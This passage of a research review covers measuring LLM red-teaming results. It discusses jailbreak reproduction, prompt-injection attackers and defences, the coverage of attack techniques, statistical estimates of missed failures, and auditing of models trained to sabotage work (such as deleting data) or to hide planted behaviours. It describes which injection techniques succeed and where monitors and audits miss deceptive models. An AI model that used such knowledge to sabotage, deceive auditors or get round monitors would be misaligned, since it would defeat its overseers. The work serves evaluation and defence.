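Researchers can rerun automated attacks under the same conditions instead of relying on published success rates. HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024), an influential early attempt at this, provided a common set of harmful requests and a common judge. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the measured success rate depended on the length of the target model's answers, which separate studies could easily set differently.

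Maple and colleagues point out that HarmBench didn't settle which variant of each attack to use. Shared test environments also go out of date, because somebody has to read each new paper, rewrite its attack for the environment and check that it works as described, which can take weeks or months.

Jailbreak Foundry automates that work. One AI model reads the paper and plans the attack, a second writes the code, and a third compares the code with the plan and requests corrections. The system took 28 minutes per attack on average. Fang and colleagues used it to reproduce 30 jailbreaks, 22 of which had published code. They tested each one with the original dataset and target, and with the original judge where possible.

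The reproduced success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points in absolute terms, ranging from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. Because the positive and negative gaps mostly cancelled, the reproduced rates were only 0.26 points higher on average. The reproductions are accurate enough to tell a strong attack from a weak one, but not to rank two attacks whose rates differ by five points.

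The average was also higher because the system tried again to fix the code when a reproduced rate was more than 10 points too low, but not when a rate was too high. These repairs reduced the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Without them, the overall average gap would have been roughly −1.5 points. The largest positive gap came partly from more persistent retries, so in that case the system had strengthened the attack instead of reproducing it.

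The system often needed more than a written description of an attack. For five attacks, the average success rate was 66.5% with only the paper and 86.3% with the paper and its published code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. Much of an attack's strength can therefore depend on details that its paper leaves out, which is another reason to distrust an average of published rates.

Fang and colleagues ran each of 30 attacks on ten models, using requests from AdvBench, and GPT-4o judged the responses. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on gpt-oss-120B. Half of the attacks never succeeded on gpt-oss-120B, yet one succeeded 82% of the time. The average would badly mislead a developer who expects attackers to try several methods and keep the best.

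The comparison between models is fairly strong because they were all tested with the same attacks, requests and judge. However, the judge's errors may differ between models, and developers may have trained some of the models on AdvBench. The comparison between attacks is weaker because each attack kept its original settings, including its budget.

Human red teaming is much harder to rerun because researchers have to bring in testers again for each new system. As with OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6, old human attacks are a poor measure of how well a new system would withstand people who can adapt to it.

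## What does coverage mean, and how much has been missed?

In the example of the 100 goals, people and a program together reached 60. That figure leaves out every harm not on the list and every kind of attack that neither tried. Coverage can mean at least five different things, and a test can do well on one and badly on another.

| Kind of coverage | What the tester counts | A possible gap |
|---|---|---|
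| Harms | Kinds of harmful outcome | Many requests about weapons, none about fraud |
| Attack techniques | Ways of getting past the safeguards | Role-play, but no requests in code |
| Settings and tools | System prompts, tools, sources of outside text | No test with the e-mail access that users will have |
| Languages | Languages of the attacks and answers | English only |
| People affected | Groups that a failure could harm | Stereotypes about women, but not about older people |

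Testing can cover every item on every list and still miss most combinations of them. Ten harms, 34 techniques, 20 languages and 5 settings make 34,000 combinations. A tester who tried each technique once, changing the harm, language and setting each time, could use every item in 34 attempts. Those attempts would cover 100% of each list but only 0.1% of the combinations.

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of uneven coverage. Its automated attacker, also called ASPIRE, looks for prompt injections that work against agents. In seven simulated domains, such as banking and online shopping, it found working attacks through all 27 places where an outsider's text could enter, such as e-mails and calendar entries. But these attacks reached only 52 of the 90 tools that let an agent change something, for example by sending money. On AgentDyn, the harder of the two benchmarks,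 they reached 27 of 63. The other 36 tools may be hard to misuse, or the search may have ended too early, and the coverage figure is consistent with both.

Coverage of harms can be just as uneven. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a test of Meta's Llama Scout with 68 goals, all about harmful content or fairness and bias. According to Help Net Security, an agent ran 674 attacks in roughly three hours and had a success rate of 85%. Thorough tests on child safety and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were still in progress.

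*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) lists 119 models that first leaked a secret in response to a French prompt. Each model appears only under the first language that worked, so the count may partly reflect the order in which the languages were tried. The result is still a good reason to test in other languages as well as English.

### Assigning people to combinations

Human testers who choose their own attacks tend to return to weaknesses they know or can easily exploit. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried to prevent this by giving each tester a specific assignment. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. For each conversation, a program filled in a template with the rule the tester should try to make the model break, how hard to push, and a use case such as looking up information. The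 tester chose a topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the program also picked a group to target, defined by race, gender or both.

The researchers also included affected people among the raters. Members of a targeted group usually rated the conversations targeting that group, while medical professionals and fact-checkers rated those in their own fields. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale. If their ratings differed by two points or more, a third person read their reasons and gave another rating.

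Weidinger and colleagues checked what STAR had covered by sorting its conversations into 20 themes, along with samples from three other sources: an earlier Anthropic exercise, a public exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON, and real conversations that users had flagged. The table shows the share of each set that fell under five of these themes.

| Theme | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
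|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 25% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Racism | 16% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Help with malicious acts | 1% | 21% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Account passwords and security | 0.3% | 0.2% | 12% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 30% |

The researchers concluded from a map of the conversations that STAR had good coverage and little clustering. The counts don't support this for the 20 themes as a whole. STAR's three largest themes account for 56% of its conversations, compared with 52% for Anthropic and 43% for DEF CON. But STAR's largest themes are the ones specified in its instructions. The method lets the organiser control where people look, so its breadth depends on what the organiser puts into the template.

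The last column shows that almost a third of the conversations users flagged were about ordinary advice, which the red teams in all three exercises hardly tested. Users could flag any unwanted behaviour, so many of these conversations may have contained unhelpful answers rather than dangerous ones.

### Many successes, few vulnerabilities

He and colleagues count distinct vulnerabilities as well as successful tests. They define a vulnerability as a combination of a consequence (such as an unauthorised payment), an injection method and a place where the text enters, for which at least one test succeeded.

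ASPIRE has two parts, one that looks for new vulnerabilities and one that builds on promising results. With only the second part, 45.5% of tests succeeded, but they revealed just 24 distinct vulnerabilities. With only the first part, fewer tests succeeded (40.0%), but they revealed 81 distinct vulnerabilities. With both parts, 52.4% of tests succeeded, and they revealed 96.

The best defence can also differ between the two measures. He et al. ran ASPIRE against an agent based on Gemini 3.7 Flash, with three defences in turn. Spotlighting marks text from outside sources, PI-Guard uses a trained detector, and MELON runs the agent again with the user's task hidden, to spot actions that don't depend on that task. Success rates are shares of tests.

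| Defence | Success rate, AgentDojo | Success rate, AgentDyn | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 |

PI-Guard lowered the success rate most on both benchmarks, but MELON removed 18 vulnerabilities, leaving 78, while PI-Guard removed 12, leaving 84. So the two measures can rank defences differently, for example if one defence blocks some attempts on every route while another closes a few routes completely. But the difference in vulnerabilities is small and has no margin of error, and ASPIRE adapts its tests to the defence, so the success rates don't come from identical attacks. The results are therefore weak evidence that MELON closes more routes than PI-Guard.

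*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) measures the variety of techniques instead. Its attacker, AutoPI, works through a list of 132 specific ways to write an injection, grouped into 34 techniques in six classes. An attacking model writes one injection of each kind, then uses a judge's comments to rewrite the failures up to three times. The search stops when an injection works. AutoPI can also skip the list and keep varying one known attack.

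The researchers ran both versions and some rival attackers on up to 949 AgentDojo scenarios, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. PIMiner draws on a library of strategies, and Climbing the Hill trains its attacking model by reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful text three times with the attacker's identity hidden, and a technique counted if at least two of the labels included it.

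| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Classes (of 6) | Techniques (of 34) | Specific ways (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, working through the list | 42.9% | 6 | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, varying one attack | 68.2% | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 6 | 21 | 38 |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the first version of AutoPI but used ten fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successful injections included a claim of authority. The ten-technique gap understates AutoPI's advantage in variety, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique. When compared at 98 successes each, AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques and Climbing the Hill averaged 16.5.

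The choice of attack technique can greatly affect security. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind report in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker was restricted to one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation. The general attacker could presumably have used that technique too, but it didn't exploit it fully.

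### How the list fixes the score

AutoPI's list is PIAtlas, which Damianakis and Psounis (2026) created in *SoK: PIAtlas* because more than 20 public datasets of prompt injections used incompatible categories. Some datasets sorted attacks by the attacker's goal, others by how the text reached the model or how it was generated. PIAtlas sorts attacks only by how the text persuades or tricks the model, such as by imitating a trusted source, hiding its meaning in code, appealing to authority or setting up a fictional scene.

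This makes attacks easier to compare, but a PIAtlas score doesn't measure coverage of the dimensions that PIAtlas leaves out. A tester could score 100% by using all 34 techniques for a single goal and only in e-mails.

Coverage also depends on how finely attacks are categorized. AutoPI's successful attacks cover 100% of classes, 91% of techniques and 59% of specific ways. For Climbing the Hill, the figures are 100%, 62% and 29%. A report that gave only the classes would show the two attackers as equals. The researchers also plan to add techniques as they appear, which will lower the scores of old tests. If they added ten techniques that AutoPI hadn't used, its technique coverage would fall from 91% to 70%.

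AutoPI also has an advantage because it writes its attacks from the same list used to score it. The researchers also measured numerically how much the attack texts differ, without using the list. Over all scenarios, PIMiner equalled AutoPI on one version of this measure and beat it on another. AutoPI led only when the researchers excluded scenarios that a simple fixed attack could break. Its lead in variety is therefore less certain than it appears from the technique counts alone (31 versus 22).

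High coverage is easier to reach when the list of categories is short. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports "full category coverage" for a test of the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers chose six categories, including data theft and the misuse of tools, and counted a category as covered if they found one sufficiently clear failure in it. Hate speech and help with weapons were not categories of their own, so the test could have ignored both and still achieved full coverage.

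Any coverage score should come with the full list of items, the list's level of detail, and the number of genuine attempts at each item. For instance, the attacks in the widely used agent benchmarks belong to only two to four of the six PIAtlas classes, so a low attack success rate on those benchmarks is not evidence about the remaining classes.

### Topics that the attacking model avoids

When a model used to write attacks refuses sensitive subjects, it can leave gaps in coverage where failures would be most serious. In early experiments for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, and the researchers trained their own attacking model instead.

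*ATTCK-R* describes a problem that is harder to notice than an open refusal. When Llama-3.3-70B was the attacker, it sometimes filled in every field of the required format without writing a real attack, then held a long conversation with the target in which nothing harmful could happen. A program that only counts conversations would record this as a test the target had passed.

Refusals can also affect how results are counted. When Damianakis and Psounis had Claude label their successful injections, the provider's safety filter blocked 5.2% of the calls. They had to leave out 123 of 3,171 broken scenarios, mostly those of rival attackers.

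Testers can find such gaps by checking a sample of attempts on each topic for real attacks. If half of the attempts on biological weapons contain no real attack, only the other half should count as attempts on that topic. A person or a less restricted model can then write the missing attacks.

### Estimating what remains unfound

Lists help find gaps that somebody can name. For failures that nobody has thought of, there is a statistical method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest will see some species hundreds of times and others once. If many have turned up only once, there are probably more that haven't turned up at all.

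Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this idea to fuzzers, which test software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. Each input corresponds to an insect, and each kind of behaviour it triggers corresponds to a species. In red teaming, each successful attack would be an insect and each failure mode a species.

Suppose a red team sorts 60 successful attacks into ten failure modes, which occurred 22, 14, 9, 5, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. The *Good–Turing* estimate of the chance that the next success will reveal a new failure mode is

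(number of failure modes seen once) / (number of successes) = 3/60 = 5%.

To see why, imagine removing one of the 60 successes at random. For 3 of the 60, the failure mode doesn't occur among the other 59, so it would have been new to a team that had seen only those. The estimate applies to the next success rather than the next attempt, so if one attempt in ten succeeds, about one attempt in 200 will reveal a new failure mode.

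*Chao's estimator* answers a different question: how many failure modes are there in total? It uses the number seen once, f₁, and the number seen twice, f₂:

estimated total = number found + f₁² / (2f₂) = 10 + 3² / (2 × 2) = 12.25.

Chao's estimator assumes that each failure mode turns up at random, λ times on average. If λ is the same for every failure mode, the numbers seen zero times, once (f₁) and twice (f₂) will be in the proportion 1 : λ : λ²/2, so the number never seen is f₁²/(2f₂). If some failure modes are rarer than others, the number never seen is larger than this. The estimator is therefore a lower bound on average, though the estimate from a single sample can still be too high.

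The red team has probably missed at least two failure modes, or nearly a fifth of the total, although only one in 20 further successful attacks would reveal one of them. Neither figure reflects severity, and a rare failure mode may well be the most dangerous.

With 60 successes, both estimates are also very uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a theorem that limits the error of the Good–Turing estimate for independent random samples. With 95% confidence, the error is at most 67 percentage points for 60 samples and about 5 points for 10,000, but few red teams have thousands of successes to sort. These limits cover the worst case, so the usual error is much smaller.

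The meaning of the estimate depends on who did the testing. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) point out in *An Upper Bound on the Probability* that a fuzzer's estimate predicts what the fuzzer will find next. Learning what users will encounter requires sampling from users' own reports. Similarly, the 5% applies to further successes by the same red team, not to ordinary users or to an attacker with different habits.

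The estimate that Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call a conservative upper bound is conservative only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the average estimate was 8.1% and the average true value was 7.7%, but the estimate was below the true value in 43% of the samples. For a developer with a single set of reports, the estimate is therefore not a guaranteed maximum.

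### Two testers and their overlap

If two testers have attacked the same system, the overlap between their findings can also be used to estimate how much both missed. Ecologists call this method *capture–recapture*. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then count how many in a second catch are already marked. Software engineers have long used the method to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a program.

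In the example of the 100 goals, people reached 30, a program reached 50, and 20 of these were the same. The people therefore reached 20 of the program's 50 goals, or 40%. If they also reached 40% of all the goals that an attacker could reach, the total is

30 × 50 / 20 = 75.

Together the testers have reached 60 goals, so about 15 reachable goals remain. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total slightly, to 74, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61 to 88. The testers may therefore have missed anywhere from almost none to almost a third of the reachable goals.

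That interval includes only random error. The formula also assumes that reaching a goal by one method makes it neither more nor less likely that the other method will reach it. This is doubtful, because some goals are easier than others for everyone. Suppose an attacker could in fact reach all 100 goals, 40 of them easily and 60 with difficulty:

| Goals | Reachable | Reached by people | Reached by the program | Reached by both |
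|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 24 | 30 | 18 |
| Hard | 60 | 6 | 20 | 2 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 50 | 20 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 75. But the testers have missed 40 reachable goals, not 15. Both favoured the easy goals, which made their overlap large and the estimate too low. Testers usually can't tell easy goals from hard ones in advance, but if they could, they could apply the formula to each group and get the correct totals of 40 and 60.

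Language models normally seem to fail more often on some inputs than on others. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that models' failures on maths problems came mainly from a small subset of inputs that repeatedly caused errors. The same is probably true of many attacks.

Other problems make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) discusses an attempt to estimate the number of citations in a body of work from two lists, citations by label and citations by name. Someone who cites by label doesn't need to cite by name as well, so the overlap was small and the estimated total was too large. A red team would create the same problem if it told its program to avoid goals that people had already reached. If the overlap fell from 20 to 5, the formula would give an estimate of 300 reachable goals, even though the list contains only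 100.

False successes also inflate the estimate. If 10 of the program's 50 successes were judging errors on goals that the people hadn't reached, the corrected estimate would be 30 × 40 / 20 = 60 reachable goals. The testers would then have found 50 of 60 reachable goals instead of 60 of 75.

### Do red teams meet the assumptions?

Good–Turing and Chao's estimator assume random sampling, which a good red team deliberately avoids. If a tester finds a weakness and keeps exploiting it, the results will contain many repeats and few failure modes seen only once, so both methods will estimate that little remains. The question generator trained by Perez and colleagues kept to one theme, so its search would have looked nearly complete by these estimates. If a tester instead drops each weakness after one success, every failure mode occurs once, and Good–Turing puts the chance that the next success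 reveals a new failure mode at 100%, however many the tester has already found.

How testers record their findings can have the same effect. If a report lists each failure mode once and discards the repeats, nobody can calculate either estimate from it. Competitions produce too many repeats when participants resubmit slight variations of a successful attack, as happened in the contest described by Dziemian and colleagues.

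Combining people with programs also makes capture–recapture harder. In Seed2Harvest, a program expands attacks that people wrote, so it will tend to succeed where they did, and the overlap between their results partly reflects this copying. For a fair estimate, people and programs would have to work separately, at least at first.

Some evidence suggests that these methods can still work when testing is adaptive. Böhme checked the estimates on AFL, a popular fuzzer that uses the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones. He ran it on six programs for a total of 8.2 months of computing time. The estimates had reasonably low bias and improved as the number of inputs grew. But a fuzzer generates far more inputs than a human red team, and software can record exactly which path an input took.

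Language models have no such automatic record, so somebody has to decide which failures count as the same kind, and small differences in those decisions can change the estimate a lot. In the example with ten failure modes, suppose a second person reviews the same attacks and responses and decides that the two successes in one of the pairs are different kinds of failure. There are now 11 failure modes, with five seen once and one seen twice, and Chao's estimate rises from about 12 to 23.5. If a third person reviews the same data and instead merges two of the failure modes originally seen only once, the estimate falls to about 9.

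In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) measured this problem for mistakes in mathematical reasoning. A judging model sorted 1,546 wrong answers from 12 models into four categories, and 50.1% of the answers fitted more than one. A program then assigned each answer to the first category that fitted. The share assigned to one of the categories ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending only on the order in which the program checked the categories.

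Native speakers of 11 languages also checked a sample. They agreed with the judging model almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (a kappa of 0.93) but hardly better than chance on whether a mistake belonged to that category (0.09). Two groups of native speakers agreed fairly well with each other (0.66). When Beesetty gave the judging model the instructions the people had used, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64, so better instructions solved much of the problem. Attacks may be easier or harder to sort than reasoning mistakes, but a red team can measure this by having two people sort the same findings separately and comparing the resulting estimates.

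### Has anyone checked these estimates on language models?

No published study appears to have checked these estimates against a known number of failures in language model red teaming. The closest test is in Theodoro (2026), *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, which used capture–recapture to estimate how many of AI agents' actions were missing from every log. Each log corresponds to a tester, and each action to a failure. A separate record, withheld from the estimator, gave the true number.

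Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the components that forwarded the logs. In the main experiment, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs (97%). He excluded the other 23 of the 300 planned runs because of problems with their data. If all 23 count as failures, the share falls to 90%.

The good result depended on having both logs of the agent's activity and a very different kind of evidence, the final state of the files and accounts it had changed. With the activity logs alone, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The components behind those logs had gone down at the same time, so the logs tended to miss the same actions. Two attacking programs built on similar models might also miss the same failures, and their large overlap would then make coverage look more complete than it was.

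Theodoro also simulated other conditions, including one in which the logs lost certain actions only a fifth more often than the rest. The interval then contained the true number just 18.7% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. Nothing in the output revealed the problem, so he concludes that one has to check the assumptions by examining how the system works.

His review of earlier work includes an attempt to estimate how complete an LLM security audit was, and a study that used several judging models to estimate the number of wrong labels in a dataset. That study's intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

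Existing collections of model errors don't show how quickly new kinds of error appear as more failures are collected. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) compares several published classifications, including one with 17 categories for more than 10,000 failures and one with 15 to 20 categories for about 300,000. The category counts may be similar because people find about that many convenient. The paper explains that to learn how quickly new kinds appear, researchers would have to draw samples of different sizes from the same failures and count the kinds in each.

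Large competitions already have the data to test estimates of how many failure modes have been missed. Researchers could sort all the successful attacks into failure modes without knowing their dates, use the earlier half to estimate how many new failure modes the later half would contain, and compare the estimate with the actual number. This wouldn't test estimates of failures that no participant found. For those, a developer could train a known set of weaknesses into a model, let people and programs attack it separately, and check whether the estimated number of missed weaknesses was right.

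## What does a test that finds no failure prove?

Suppose a red team makes 520 attempts, one for each request in AdvBench, and the judge counts none of them as successful. The true success rate may still be above zero, but it is unlikely to be high. As with attack budgets, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

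(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996), rounded up. The bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174, for 520 attempts and 0.14% for 2,100 attempts.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Doctors use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

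The 95% means that if the model's true failure rate were above 0.57%, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failure. It doesn't mean that this model's rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on what we believed about the rate before the test.

The bound applies only to the goals, attack, settings and judge in the test. It is too low if many attempts are variants of one another, because of the design effect, or if the judge misses successes. If the judge recognises only 60% of real successes, the bound rises from 0.57% to about 0.96%. Even at a rate just under 0.57%, a persistent attacker would have a 99.7% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts.

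### How often an unsafe model passes

The same formula gives the risk of false reassurance. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 59% chance (0.999⁵²⁰) of completing 520 trials without a failure. The table, based on figures from Kaur, shows how often a test would find no failures in a model with a given failure rate.

| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
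|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how a model reacted when software tools failed at random, at rates the researchers had set. At the three lowest rates, from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in 10,000, they ran 50 trials in each of 90 conditions, and no tool failed. They could expect only 2.4 failures across all 4,500 trials. Anyone who didn't know the rates could have concluded that the tools never fail.

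Researchers also find rare failures by sending a model the same request many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without any jailbreak. With one response per request and no randomness, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 responses per request at a temperature of 1.0, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. Errors in judging the responses may inflate the second figure, but the increase is large enough to show that a single refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse the next time.

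### How far a clean result should change our minds

Kaur uses a likelihood ratio to measure how much more confident we should be after a clean result, which an upper bound doesn't measure. The ratio takes four steps to calculate.

1. Choose two failure rates to compare, one elevated and one acceptable. Kaur mostly sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one, for example 1 in 2,000 against 1 in 1,000.
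2. Calculate the chance of a clean result at each rate. For 520 trials, it is 59.4% at the elevated rate and 77.1% at the acceptable one.
3. Divide the first by the second. The likelihood ratio is 0.77.
4. Multiply the earlier odds of the elevated rate by this ratio. If the two rates seemed equally likely before the test, the probability of the elevated one falls from 50% to 44%.

In general, for an elevated rate p₁ and an acceptable rate p₀, the ratio is

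[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

For rare harms, a clean result is likely at either rate, so the ratio is close to 1 and the test barely changes our beliefs. Choosing a much stricter acceptable rate helps little. Even if we compare an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000 with an acceptable rate of zero, a clean result on 520 trials only lowers the probability of the elevated rate from 50% to 37%.

If n trials produce exactly one failure, the ratio is instead (p₁/p₀) × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻¹. The next table applies both formulas to 520 trials, starting from a 50% probability of the elevated rate.

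| Elevated rate | Acceptable rate | Probability of elevated rate after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 49% | 66% |

Finding one failure changes the probability more than finding none does for the two rarer harms, but less for the most common one. The two results are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is about 1 in 750, and that rate is inversely proportional to the number of trials.

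Kaur uses this result to defend benchmarks, since a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. That is true, but less surprising than it sounds. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100, we would expect about five failures in 520 trials, so seeing only one is also evidence for the acceptable rate. A clean result and a single failure support opposite conclusions, with the clean result as the stronger evidence, only when the elevated rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. This comparison applies only to how often a model fails, since one genuine, reproducible failure is still enough to show that it can fail.

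### How many trials are enough?

Kaur rearranges the formulas to find how many independent trials, all without a failure, would support a given claim. The acceptable rate is again half the elevated rate.

| Aim | Elevated rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with the elevated rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds of the elevated rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
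| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The right row depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, those odds must fall by a factor of 100 before release is the better choice. AdvBench's 520 requests are too few to lower the odds that far, even for a failure rate of 1 in 100.

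Comparing two models' failure rates takes more trials than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. If an old model fails on 1 in 100 prompts and a new one fails half as often, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Kaur assumes that nobody could feasibly run more than 100,000 trials, and concludes that developers should stop relying on clean benchmark results for harms much rarer than about 1 in 70,000 and look for other evidence. OpenAI has analysed more than a million conversations for one study of ordinary use, although testing for rare, catastrophic misuse requires realistic attacks, and it would be hard to write 92,097 independent ones.

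### When a skilled attacker fails

Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts, provided that their success depends on whether the model is safe. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

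For the invented campaign described earlier, with a q₁ of 90% and a q₀ of 10%, finding no failure cuts the odds by a factor of nine. Two such campaigns that find nothing cut them by a factor of 81. If q₀ is 85% instead of 10%, even five cut them by less than a factor of eight. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to cut the odds by a factor of nine when the two failure rates being compared are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000.

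These calculations count a whole campaign as one trial, however many attempts it contains. An expert who makes 100 attempts and learns from each has not run 100 independent trials, because a mistaken idea early on can spoil all the later attempts. A second trial requires someone, ideally a different person, to start again without knowledge of the first campaign. Kaur considers counting attempts as separate trials the most likely way for evaluators to overstate their evidence.

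The rule of three shows how large the overstatement can be. If the 100 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate per attempt would be about 3%. After a single failed campaign, the upper bound on the chance that another such campaign succeeds is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. The bound falls to 26% after ten failed campaigns, and it takes 59 failed campaigns to bring it below 5%.

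What a test proves also depends on whether an attacker can keep partial progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a published test of whether AI agents could complete a dangerous four-step task. The testers started an agent ten times at the beginning of each step, and it failed all 40 times. From this record, the paper calculates how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning of the task, so that it needs four successes in a row, but only 10 if it keeps each step it has completed.

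So the same 40 failures support very different claims. An attacker who can save a promising conversation and return to it is probably closer to the second case. Both figures also depend on three assumptions that the test can't check: that no other route to the goal exists, that the agent does no better in real use than from the prepared starting points, and that it doesn't improve between attempts.

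### Trying the test on a model known to be unsafe

Testers can estimate q₁ by running the same procedure on a model they know to be unsafe (a positive control). They also need an acceptable model to estimate q₀. Kaur says that developers routinely build unsafe reference models but almost never publish how often their tests catch these models.

Anthropic published one such trial in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The team trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. An automated agent tested these three and two harmless versions, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which was which then had two hours to study the results, and he identified all five correctly.

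The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of them. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores, which is a good argument for having people read the results of automated tests.

Five models are too few to estimate the detection rate or the false-alarm rate well. Detecting all three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and falsely accusing neither of the other two models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. Treutlein and colleagues also emphasise that the saboteurs did not try to hide, so the result can't be extended to models that do.

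Larger trials have found lower detection rates. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit to it. An investigating agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. At the higher rate, a search that found nothing would lower the probability of a planted behaviour only from 50% to 30%, even if the agent never raised a false alarm.

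The agent's success rate varied widely by behaviour. With chat access, it identified a behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. A control is therefore useful only for failures similar to the one planted in it.

AuditBench has no harmless models, so it provides no false-alarm rate. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for an agent that looks for models deliberately trained to be harmful. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful models. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds that a model is harmful by about 56, but a clean result divides them by only about 2.3.

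### Test prompts and real use

Finding no failures on one set of prompts doesn't limit the possible failure rate on another unless we have reason to think the two sets are alike. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the users' queries.

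This is good evidence that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, which they were never meant to do, but it doesn't show that they differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

For ordinary use, developers can test on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to predict how often the model would give them after release, then checked the prediction against real traffic. On average, the predicted and real rates differed by a factor of 1.75.

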